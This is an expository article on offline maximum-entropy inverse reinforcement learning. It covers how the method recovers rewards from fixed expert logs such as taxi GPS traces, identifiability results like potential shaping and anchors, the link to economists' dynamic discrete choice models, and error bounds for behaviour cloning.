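# Offline maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards from fixed expert logs

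## The problem of inferring a reward from a fixed record of decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from a record of someone's decisions, the reward they were pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse problem matters when nobody can write down the reward but many people can do the task. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives as examples economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to learn the trade-offs behind physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who have recordings of expert pilots.

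In the offline version, the learning algorithm has only the fixed record. It cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the expert for another demonstration. Maximum-entropy methods approach this problem by assuming that the expert is more likely to take better actions than worse ones, but that no action has probability zero. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

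### A taxi log

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to know what taxi drivers were trading off when they picked a route. They collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips.

In the cab example, the state s is the road segment the cab is on, one of more than 300,000. The action a is the driver's next move, a transition at an intersection, and the map contains about 900,000 of these. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. They are trivial on a road map, since a left turn puts the cab on the street to the left, but far from trivial for a physician who changes a dose and waits to see how the patient's blood pressure responds. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each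 state. The reward r(s,a) scores a single step. For a driver it is negative, a penalty that combines time, fuel, stress and safety.

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. Ziebart's team could do without it because taxi trips end and costs stop at the destination, but processes with no natural end need it. Analysts usually fix γ in advance because it cannot be identified from observed choices without further assumptions or information, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

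The expert log is then a list of triples (s, a, s′) recording where the cab was, what the driver did, and where the cab ended up. It does not record the reward. It also covers only the choices the driver made, so where the dynamics are unknown, it gives no direct evidence of what would have followed from a different choice.

How often a pair (s,a) turns up in the log depends on how much time the expert spends there. The technical name for that share of time is occupancy:

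d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum is the policy's expected number of visits to the pair, with later visits discounted, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values across all pairs add up to one. Kang treats the log as independent draws from the expert's occupancy. This is an idealisation, because a real log consists of whole trips in which each row depends on the one before.

Ziebart's team described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road, miles at each speed and number of hard left turns, and learned one weight per count rather than one per street. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), explains that they did this because a driver's preferences for kinds of road, unlike preferences for particular roads, carry over to places where the driver has never been.

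### The maximum-entropy model

A reward should explain the logged actions, but real decisions vary too much for it to do so by making every logged action the best available. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. When they asked 21 students how they would make one familiar journey, no route ever got more than 8 votes. A perfectly optimal policy generally picks one action per state, so it cannot account for two drivers with the same destination who turn different ways at the same corner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem statistical degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with both drivers because it makes all actions equally good, but for the same reason it cannot explain why either driver chose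 one turn over the other.

The maximum-entropy model gets around this by changing what the expert maximises. At each step the expert collects the reward plus the entropy of its own choice, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero for a policy that always does the same thing in a state, and it reaches log n for one that picks evenly among n actions. The expert's objective is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

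The choice probabilities follow from this in a few lines. Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, the most that the expert can expect to collect from there on, entropy included. Let Q(s,a) be the soft value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. In a given state the expert has to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H, subject to their adding up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier η for that constraint, the derivative with respect to π(a|s) vanishes when

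Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0

So Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same number for every action. Because the probabilities sum to one, that number must be log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), and because the maximised objective is just the average of Q − log π, it is also V(s). This gives the whole model:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The last two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. "Soft" refers to the log-sum-exp, which approximates the maximum: it is never below the largest Q and never more than log n above it. Kang proves that applying the equation repeatedly to any bounded guess at Q multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ each round. Each reward therefore determines exactly one Q and one policy, but many rewards lead to the same policy.

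Suppose that two routes home have soft values of −10 and −11. The model gives the better route a probability of 73% and the worse one 27%, and the soft value at the fork is about −9.69, slightly higher than that of the better route alone. If every reward doubles, the gap becomes 2 and the split becomes 88% to 12%. The size of the reward therefore reflects how consistent the expert is, and nobody can tell from choices alone whether an expert cares a lot about the task or little about entropy. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention and set the weight on entropy to one.

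The entropy in the continuation value changes the predicted choices, as a small example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three routes from A to B have the same total reward. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a first road and fork later. Under an older rule, the probability of each action depends only on the best route available after it. The two roads out of A therefore tie, and the routes get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Under the maximum-entropy model, without discounting, the fork adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, so two thirds of the traffic takes that road and each route gets a third.

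On trips held back from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the driven one for 78.79% of the distance, compared with 77.30% for the older rule and 72.38% for a fastest-route predictor. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning preferences, and only a little from this treatment of forks. The treatment also has a drawback, because the model gives drivers a higher probability of using a road if the map happens to show it as two identical parallel ones.

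The name "maximum entropy" comes from a different derivation. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A sensible model of that driver should produce the same totals, on average, on the same trips. Ziebart and colleagues, who give this example, note that absurd models can also match the totals, such as one that avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, when it circles for 136 miles. They therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the totals, because it adds no assumptions beyond them. In this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer work through the general version, in which the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

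### Fitting a reward to the log

Each candidate reward r_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, implies a policy π_θ. Fitting means choosing the θ under which the logged actions are most probable. With the steps of a trip discounted as the rewards are, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This expression simplifies a good deal. By the model's own equations, log π_θ(a|s) equals r_θ(s,a) + γ E[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s). Along a trajectory, the value added at the end of one step cancels on average against the value subtracted at the start of the next, and what remains is

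L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

The first term is what the expert earns under the candidate reward. The second is the most any policy could earn from the same starting points, counting entropy. A good reward leaves the expert as little room for improvement as possible.

The gradient now comes almost for free. Raise the reward of one pair (s,a) slightly. The expert's earnings go up in proportion to the expert's discounted visits to that pair. The value V_θ(s₀) goes up in proportion to the current policy's visits. (The current policy also shifts in response, but it was optimal to begin with, so the shift has no first-order effect.) When each pair has its own free reward, the derivative is

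∂L/∂r(s,a) = [ d^expert(s,a) − d^π_θ(s,a) ] / (1 − γ)

The update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes, until the two occupancies agree. If the current policy makes 900 left turns on trips where the cabbies made 400, the reward for left turns has to fall. With rewards built from features, agreement means equal feature totals, the matching condition in the interstate-and-bridges example. Rawat and Rust pair the discounted gradient with a likelihood that weights all steps equally, but for γ below one the gradient is not exactly that of the likelihood.

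The expert term of the gradient is a count over the log and only has to be computed once. The other term depends on which states the current policy visits, and estimating this normally requires access to the environment.

Ziebart and colleagues compute it in two passes over the map. A backward pass starts at the destination and finds exp V(s) for every road segment, which is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the turn probabilities. A forward pass releases one unit of traffic at the origin, splits it according to those probabilities, and adds up the flow over each segment. Both passes use the probabilities P(s′|s,a). Even a small change in the reward can change turn probabilities across the whole network, so they have to run both passes again after each change.

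Inferring a reward takes a lot of computation even with a perfect map of the environment. Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), observe that most methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step. To fit route preferences on a road graph of 200 million states, they split the world into regions with separately trained rewards, compressed the graph, and initialized the backward pass with the best route to the destination to make it converge sooner.

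Google could write the dynamics down because it had the map. When no one can do that, the usual substitute is to run the current policy in the real environment or a simulator and count how often it visits each state. An offline learner can't do that either, so every offline method has to get the second half of the gradient another way or rearrange the problem so that it drops out. The current policy may well also reach states the expert never visited.

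### What the learner has to work with

In the harder of the two data settings for offline methods, the expert log is the only data. Each triple of state, action and next state is evidence of both which action the expert preferred and where that action leads. The log contains no evidence of where the actions the expert avoided would lead.

The other setting adds a supplementary log of triples, also without rewards, from other and often worse behaviour in the same environment. In the taxi example, these could be GPS traces from visitors who keep getting lost. The visitors' turns don't show what cabbies want, so the learner leaves them out of the likelihood, but they do show where the streets lead. The learner has to know which log each triple came from, because a method that pooled the two would treat the visitors' mistakes as the cabbies' choices. The original taxi study doesn't strictly fit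 either setting, because it had the whole road network as well as a fixed log.

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy π(a|s) directly to the logged state-action pairs by supervised learning. It needs neither the next state s′ nor a simulator. Its known weakness is that small errors lead the learner into states absent from the logs, and Barnes and colleagues cite a result that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

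Recovering the reward is useful largely because it can stay the same when a change in circumstances requires a new policy. With one reward for each state and action, Barnes and colleagues can serve any destination by fixing the reward at the endpoint and searching for the best route. A table of policies would need a separate entry for every combination of state, action and destination. When a road jams, the reward for using it falls, and in the model of Ziebart and colleagues alternative routes become more probable without a change to any other reward. A cloned policy would need examples of such jams in its training data, or further training on them. These advantages assume that the recovered reward is the one the expert had in mind, not just one that fits the recorded decisions.

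Offline reinforcement learning also can't collect new data, but it is easier in one respect because its log records a reward with every transition. The algorithm can use these rewards to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and it may learn a better policy than the one that produced the data. In the inverse problem, the log contains no rewards, so the only evidence that an action is good is that the expert chose it.

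### Two histories of one model

Barnes and colleagues trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in control theory in 1964. The two lines of work most relevant here developed later and largely independently.

Economists study this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Daniel McFadden had modelled one-off choices, such as which product to buy, by assuming that people maximise a utility the analyst only partly observes. In 1987 John Rust extended this to choices that have future consequences, and he estimated such models by solving the decision problem again for each trial set of parameters.

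In machine learning, work on this problem starts with Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed the expert was optimal, characterised the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and derived three algorithms. To choose from the set, they preferred rewards under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by a clear margin. This works badly when the expert is inconsistent, because there may be no reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly best. The 2008 taxi paper replaced the margin with a probability distribution over routes.

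The original maximum-entropy derivation was sound for road maps but only approximate where actions have random outcomes, and Ziebart and co-authors corrected it in 2010. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses. Maximising this sum biases the model towards actions with unpredictable outcomes, such as taking a road because its drawbridge is unpredictable. The 2010 version maximises only causal entropy, which is the entropy of the agent's choices given what it knows at the time. The derivation above uses this version throughout.

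Economists had by then been using the same equations for two decades, but from a different premise. In their model, the driver sees a private shock ε(a) for every possible turn at each corner (low sun on one street, a double-parked delivery van on another) and always takes the turn with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The choice looks random to the analyst only because the log does not record the shocks.

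Everything then depends on the distribution of the shocks. Suppose that they are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). The chance that every option falls below some level x is a product of such terms, and it collapses neatly:

Πₐ exp(−e^(−(x − Q(s,a)))) = exp(−e^(−(x − V(s)))), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The best option is thus itself Gumbel-distributed, with its location at exactly the soft value V(s). A similar calculation gives the probability that option a comes out on top, and it is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Once the shocks are shifted to have mean zero, the expected value of arriving in a state is V(s), and the equation for Q is the soft Bellman equation again. (Without the shift, every Q moves by the same constant and the choices stay as they were.)

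Kang states as a theorem that a dynamic discrete choice model with mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale and a maximum-entropy model with an entropy weight of one produce the same Q, policy and distribution of logged trajectories when they share the same reward, dynamics and discount. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish an expert who randomises from one who reacts to things the analyst cannot see, however many triples are logged. With γ = 0, both models reduce to McFadden's one-off choice model.

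The two readings differ in what they claim about people. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own decisions, and prefer to treat the entropy term as the average of the payoffs that the analyst didn't observe. This reading makes the assumptions easier to question. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel form and the independence over time restrictive, and attribute both to the need for formulas that can be computed. For example, a driver whose cab has a weak engine avoids steep streets all week, so the unobserved payoffs are not independent from one corner to the next. If the log leaves out the engine, the fitted reward will make the driver appear to dislike hills.

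## What theorems say an expert's log can identify

More data would not remove the driver's apparent dislike of hills. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an analyst with an infinitely long expert log could recover both the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly by counting. A softmax expert tries every action sooner or later, so counting works whenever it is possible to get from any state to any other. Even without the gaps and sampling noise of real logs, the analyst would still have to work out which rewards could have produced the policy.

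### The inversion formula

Under the maximum-entropy model, log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the soft value V together determine the reward. The log supplies everything except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V is compatible with the policy.

To prove this, let v be any function of the state and define the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. Then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals log π(a|s) + v(s), and the log-sum-exp of this over actions is v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v is the only solution of the soft Bellman equation for this reward. The resulting policy is exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s), which is the expert's.

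Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. On the taxi study's map, a discounted model would leave about 300,000, one per road segment. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with establishing this ambiguity for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

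Two rewards that lead to the same policy can therefore differ only through V. If Φ(s) is the amount by which one V exceeds the other, the rewards are related by

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng and co-authors described in 1999, and Φ is the potential. Shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the expert enters the state and subtracts it when the expert leaves. Over an endless trajectory these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no decision can affect. The feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal, consists of the rewards that shaping can produce from the true one.

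The softmax assumption narrows the set of rewards that fit the log. If the expert always took the best action, the log would show which action was best in each state but not by how much. For a softmax expert, log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), so the log gives the difference in Q between any two actions in the same state. It does not show how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the value of the states that follow.

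The formula also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let it depend on the next state too, and find structure that the analysis by Cao and colleagues does not capture. One source of extra ambiguity is that, in a fixed environment, only the average reward over possible next states affects behaviour, so the log contains no evidence of how the reward varies among them.

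### An example with two states

A minimal example has two states, 0 and 1. From either state, action L leads to state 0 and action R leads to state 1. The reward is 1 for each step that begins in state 1 and 0 for each step that begins in state 0, and γ is 0.9. Since the actions lead to the same two states from either state, V(1) exceeds V(0) by the difference in reward, which is 1. Q is therefore 0.9 higher for R than for L in both states, so the expert picks R with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 0.711.

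Now shape the reward with a potential of 0 in state 0 and c in state 1.

| Reward | L in state 0 | R in state 0 | L in state 1 | R in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any c | 0 | 0.9c | 1 − c | 1 − 0.1c |
| c = 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| c = 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Every row predicts that the expert will pick R 71.1% of the time in both states. With c = 0, the expert likes being in state 1. With c = 1, it does not care where it is and likes moving right. An infinitely long log cannot separate the two. (Adding the same constant to all four rewards changes nothing either. That constant and c are the two free numbers that the count predicts for two states.)

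Some questions have the same answer for every c. Starting in state 0, a policy that always chooses R earns a discounted total that is 9 higher than that of a policy that always chooses L, whichever row's reward is used. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward in the feasible set, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor are the ones the expert faced. A hospital that wants to compare two treatment rules by its own physicians' standards, on the patients it already sees, may therefore not need to choose a single reward.

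### What a perfect fit is worth

Setting V to zero everywhere in the inversion formula gives the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator that fits the observed behaviour perfectly. In the two-state example it assigns −1.24 to L and −0.34 to R, which is the c = 1 row with 1.24 subtracted from each entry. The construction works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, including that of a driver who chooses every turn at random.

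If the reward can be anything, maximising the likelihood only reproduces the expert's action frequencies. Behaviour cloning estimates these directly, without a discount factor or the soft Bellman equation. When a maximum-entropy method predicts held-out decisions better than behaviour cloning does, some restriction on the reward must explain the improvement. This restriction may be implicit, such as a neural network's bias towards smooth functions.

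Restricting the reward helps because, together with the dynamics, it links the expert's behaviour in different states. Suppose the reward in the two-state example can depend only on the state. The preference for R over L then comes entirely from where the two actions lead, and they lead to the same places from both states. The expert must therefore choose R with the same probability in both states. An analyst with a thousand decisions from state 0 and none from state 1 could use this to estimate how often the expert would choose R in state 1. Behaviour cloning could not do this without an assumption about how the states resemble each other, and neither could a maximum-entropy method with an unrestricted reward.

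A restriction like this can also be false. For example, if the expert picks R 71% of the time in state 0 and 50% of the time in state 1, no state-only reward fits those choices.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, as the taxi study did, has a similar effect, although the features can include a shaping term. Suppose one feature measures how much closer each move brings the cab to its destination. Without discounting, every route from A to B has the same total for this feature, so no log of trips from A to B can determine its weight. Rolland, Viano and colleagues give a rank test for feature-based rewards with two experts in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and note that rewards become easier to identify as the set of features shrinks.

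### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the two-state example, a state-only reward must assign the same value to L and R in state 0. The two entries are 0 and 0.9c, so c must be 0, and the analyst recovers the true reward up to a constant.

The best-known general result of this kind belongs to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018. Their method trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of the current policy, and it normally needs an environment in which to run that policy. The theorem, however, is about what a perfectly trained classifier would contain, so it bears on fixed logs too. In Kang's restatement, the classifier scores each transition by

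g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

where g is supposed to end up as the reward and h as the soft value. Once the policy matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than guess, this score equals log π(a|s).

If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) also equals log π(a|s), so the two expressions must agree on every transition. If the expert can reach two states x and y in one step from the same state, subtracting the equation for one transition from the equation for the other shows that h − V takes the same value at x and y. Two such states are linked. If chains of links connect all the states, h − V is constant, and g is the true reward plus a constant. In the two-state example, state 0 leads to both states, so they are linked.

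The condition fails in some ordinary environments, such as a delivery job that always alternates between loading and driving. In that job, adding a fixed amount to the reward of every loading state and subtracting that amount divided by γ from the reward of every driving state changes no decisions.

Cao and colleagues object, more seriously, that Fu, Luo and Levine did not say precisely what role the actions play, and that on some readings their condition is too weak. For example, an environment might have only one action, which can lead at random from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the analyst learns nothing about the reward from watching the expert, because the expert never has a choice.

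Cao and colleagues derive the exact condition for the log to determine a state-only reward up to a constant. It does so if and only if every function of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions available in each state is constant. When the dynamics are deterministic, links between states are enough to guarantee this. When outcomes are random, the links are enough if each state also has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

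Many realistic problems fail this test. Rolland and colleagues consider variables whose next value depends only on their current one, and their examples include weather, customer demand and the stock market. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the full reward. For example, a cab driver's actions don't change the expected next value of any function of the weather, so a log of trips cannot show whether the driver enjoys sunshine. This ambiguity seems fairly harmless for planning, as long as actions can't affect the variable.

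Kang checks each condition of the 2018 theorem and finds that all of them are necessary. If g may depend on the action, every reward in the shaping family is possible again. If outcomes are random, the classifier's score varies with the next state while log π(a|s) does not, so the two may never match exactly. Later work fixes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with an estimate of its expected value, but the condition on the dynamics must still hold. If training stops before reaching the exact solution, the score reflects the current policy as well as the expert.

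There is also the question of whether a state-only reward is believable. It suits tasks that are about reaching or holding a position. It suits the taxi study less well, because a hard left turn is a property of the move, and a state-only reward would miss it unless the state recorded the last turn. Before giving up on the restriction, an analyst can check it. A state-only reward fits only if one function V satisfies

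log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ ( E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b] )

for all states and all pairs of actions a and b. With more than two actions, there are more independent equations here than unknowns. When no V satisfies them all, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense keeps the reward's dependence on actions as small as possible.

### Anchors

Economists usually assume instead that they know the payoff of one action in every state. This known payoff is an anchor. For instance, they might plausibly assume that a customer who leaves a shop without buying anything gets a payoff of zero from the visit.

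Kang's proof that an anchor is sufficient follows from the inversion formula. If action b pays zero in state s, the formula becomes

V(s) = −log π(b|s) + γ E[V(s′)|s,b]

This is the value equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action and collects −log π(b|s) at each step. It has one solution, and substituting that V into the formula gives the reward of every other action. The argument holds even when outcomes are random and rewards depend on actions, and it does not require linked states.

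Suppose an analyst of the two-state example assumes that L always has reward 0. In the log, −log π(L|s) = 1.241 in both states. The equation for state 0 is V(0) = 1.241 + 0.9V(0), which gives V(0) = 12.41, and the equation for state 1 is V(1) = 1.241 + 0.9V(0), which also gives 12.41. The formula then assigns R a reward of 0.9 in both states, which is the c = 1 row. The assumption is wrong only for L in state 1, whose true reward is 1, but it leads the analyst to conclude that the expert likes moving right and doesn't care about state 1. The fitted model still predicts R 71.1% of the time, which matches the log.

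Anchoring R at zero instead gives c = 1 as well, with every reward 0.9 lower. Van der Laan and colleagues study a broader class of assumptions, which fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A reference policy that always takes the same action gives an ordinary anchor, while a uniform one with an average of zero makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the two-state example, every rule that uses the same reference policy and the same average in both states gives c = 1, because such a rule excludes the true difference in reward between the states. Van der Laan and colleagues mention a better source for the averages, a separate dataset that records rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy.

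Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. An anchor supplies n equations for the n free numbers, so it rules out no policy and cannot worsen the fit to any log, but it can still give the wrong reward. Evidence for an anchor therefore has to come from outside the log, whereas the log can contradict a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues prove that another log of the same preferences, under sufficiently different dynamics, can also determine c. The harm from assuming c = 1 depends on whether the dynamics later change.

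### Discount factor and temperature

Both routes take the discount factor as given. The inversion formula works for any γ below one, so an analyst who allows any reward can fit the log with any such γ. In the two-state example, an expert with γ = 0 whose reward for R is 0.9 higher than for L would pick R 71.1% of the time.

When the reward depends only on the state, the assumed discount factor γ matters, because the reward for state 1 must exceed that for state 0 by 0.9/γ. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 instead of the true 0.9 concludes that state 1 is worth 1.8 more, while one who assumes 0.99 gets 0.91. At γ = 0 no state-only reward fits, because an expert who ignores the future would have no reason to prefer either action. Rawat and Rust report Abbring and Daljord's (2020) result that choices can determine the discount factor under certain restrictions on the reward, if the expert's beliefs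 about the dynamics are correct.

The expert's choices depend only on the ratio of the reward to the weight on entropy, often called the temperature. If the true temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every recovered reward is half its true size, but the ranking of policies by the reward they earn stays the same.

### Experts who are not softmax choosers

So far we have assumed that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. Real experts don't, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human choice could be free of error. They ask whether a small error in the model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

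Skalse and Abate analyze three models of the expert: perfect optimality, maximum entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert applies a softmax to ordinary action values with no entropy term. For each model, they prove necessary and sufficient conditions on how the expert's actual policy can differ from the model without making the inferred reward faulty. They also analyze misspecified parameters, such as the discount factor. Because the results concern the models themselves, they apply to every algorithm built on those models, however much data it has.

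The two-state example shows how such errors can arise. Suppose the expert always aims for state 1 but presses the wrong button 28.9% of the time. The log would look the same as before, whether the reward for state 1 were 1 or 100. An analyst who assumes a softmax expert and a state-only reward would correctly infer that the expert prefers state 1, but the estimated reward of 1 would reflect the rate of slips, not the strength of that preference.

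The problem is worse if the slips depend on the state. Suppose the button is hard to see in state 1, and the expert gets it wrong half the time there. With L anchored at zero, the inversion formula gives R a reward of 1.39 in state 0 and 0.49 in state 1. The model fits perfectly, so the analyst reports that the expert enjoys moving right nearly three times as much from state 0 as from state 1. No state-only reward fits this data, so an analyst who had insisted on one would at least have noticed the misfit.

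Skalse and Abate also review earlier evidence that such errors can be large. Chan and co-authors (2021) tried many models of choice from behavioural psychology and confirmed empirically that a wrong model can badly distort the inferred reward, and that the distortion shrinks as the model improves. Freedman and co-authors (2020) found that the consequences can be catastrophic when analysts are wrong about which options the expert had. Most inverse methods may also get discounting wrong, because they assume a constant factor per step, while much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, putting extra weight on the immediate present.

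Learning the model of the expert from the same log does not easily solve the identification problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that when a learner jointly infers the reward and the expert's way of choosing from one stream of behaviour, degenerate solutions always exist, even if the learner favours explanations that are simple overall.

One defense of the softmax model is the economists' reading, which treats its randomness as payoffs missing from the log rather than as error. Rawat and Rust also cite Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive softmax choices for a person who incurs a penalty, measured by entropy, for learning about the options before choosing. That derivation covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require adding the expert's changing beliefs to the state. Bayesian simulation methods can relax the Gumbel and independence assumptions, though they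 take more computation.

Another reply is that a reward can be useful without being true. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation, where the inferred reward only has to help the learner copy the expert. The argument does not apply when the goal is to learn what trade-offs a physician makes.

These replies make the softmax model a reasonable default, but they aren't evidence that a given expert follows it. The log can't provide that evidence either if the reward is unrestricted, because the model then fits every policy that gives all actions positive probability.

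The expert's beliefs raise the same difficulty. The inversion formula uses the true dynamics, whereas people act on what they think will happen. Rawat and Rust describe professional tennis as one setting where analysts can study beliefs directly. There it is reasonable to assume that the server's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With this reward and some restrictions on the form of beliefs, Anderson and co-authors (2025) could infer from the direction of serves how players think each serve affects their chance of winning.

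## What theorems say about gaps in the log

The identification results assume an infinitely long log. A finite log gives poor estimates of how often the expert takes rare actions and where those actions lead, and no information about states the expert never visits.

### Three effects of finite data

The recovered reward depends on log π(a|s), which is hard to estimate for actions the expert rarely takes. If the log contains 100 visits to a state, an action that the expert takes there with probability 0.01 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, chance of never appearing in them. Its probability estimated by simple counting would then be zero, and its reward minus infinity. More generally, after n visits the standard error of the estimated log-probability of an action with probability p is roughly √((1 − p)/(np)). For n = 100, this is about 1 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.5. Estimating the rare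 action's log-probability as precisely as the common one's would take 9,900 visits.

An error of 1 is serious in this model because a gap of 1 in Q changes the odds between two actions by a factor of 2.7. It is worse if the rare action is the anchor. An error in the anchor's log-probability shifts the reward of every other action in that state, so the anchor should be an action the expert takes often.

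The dynamics matter because the recovered reward also depends on E[V(s′)], the expected soft value of the next state. If the expert took an action only once, the log contains only one next state for it. Suppose the action is equally likely to lead to either of two states whose soft values differ by 10. An estimate of E[V(s′)] from one record is off by 5, while an estimate from 100 records has a standard error of 0.5. A supplementary log can provide more records of that action.

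The log contains no action frequencies or next states for states that the expert never visits, so the data do not constrain the reward there. A maximum-entropy expert would eventually fill these gaps, but this can take far too long. An action whose Q is 10 below the soft value of the state has probability e⁻¹⁰, so the expert takes it about once in 22,000 visits. A log of ordinary size would look as if the expert never took it. Theorems about perfectly optimal experts, who never take some actions, are therefore relevant to maximum-entropy methods even though they assume a different model.

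### How small errors compound

A policy fitted to the log makes few mistakes in states that the expert often visited, but it eventually makes one, and the cab turns into a street that cabbies don't use. The log has few examples of what to do there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the cab somewhere even less familiar. The resulting difference between the states in the log and the states the policy visits is called distribution shift.

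The classical bound for behaviour cloning comes from adding up the possible damage. Suppose that a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and that in the expert's states the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it earns nothing after its first mistake. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability at most ε and costs at most H − t + 1. Summing over t gives a loss of at most

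εH(H + 1)/2

A policy with an error rate of ε = 0.001 loses at most 0.055 on a 10-step task and up to about 5 on a 100-step task. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a policy can lose this much in an environment with three states.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed much of this growth. They analysed the version of behaviour cloning that maximises the likelihood of the logged actions, and they asked how often the cloned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory, instead of how often it does so per step. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

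loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of logged trajectories, R is the largest possible total reward of a trajectory, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, however long the trajectories are.

The older argument is too pessimistic because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. Rare mistakes can spoil many trajectories only if they are spread out, with about one in each, but then the learner can detect the bad policy from many of the logged trajectories and rejects it. Mistakes that are hard to detect must be concentrated in a few trajectories, so they spoil only those few.

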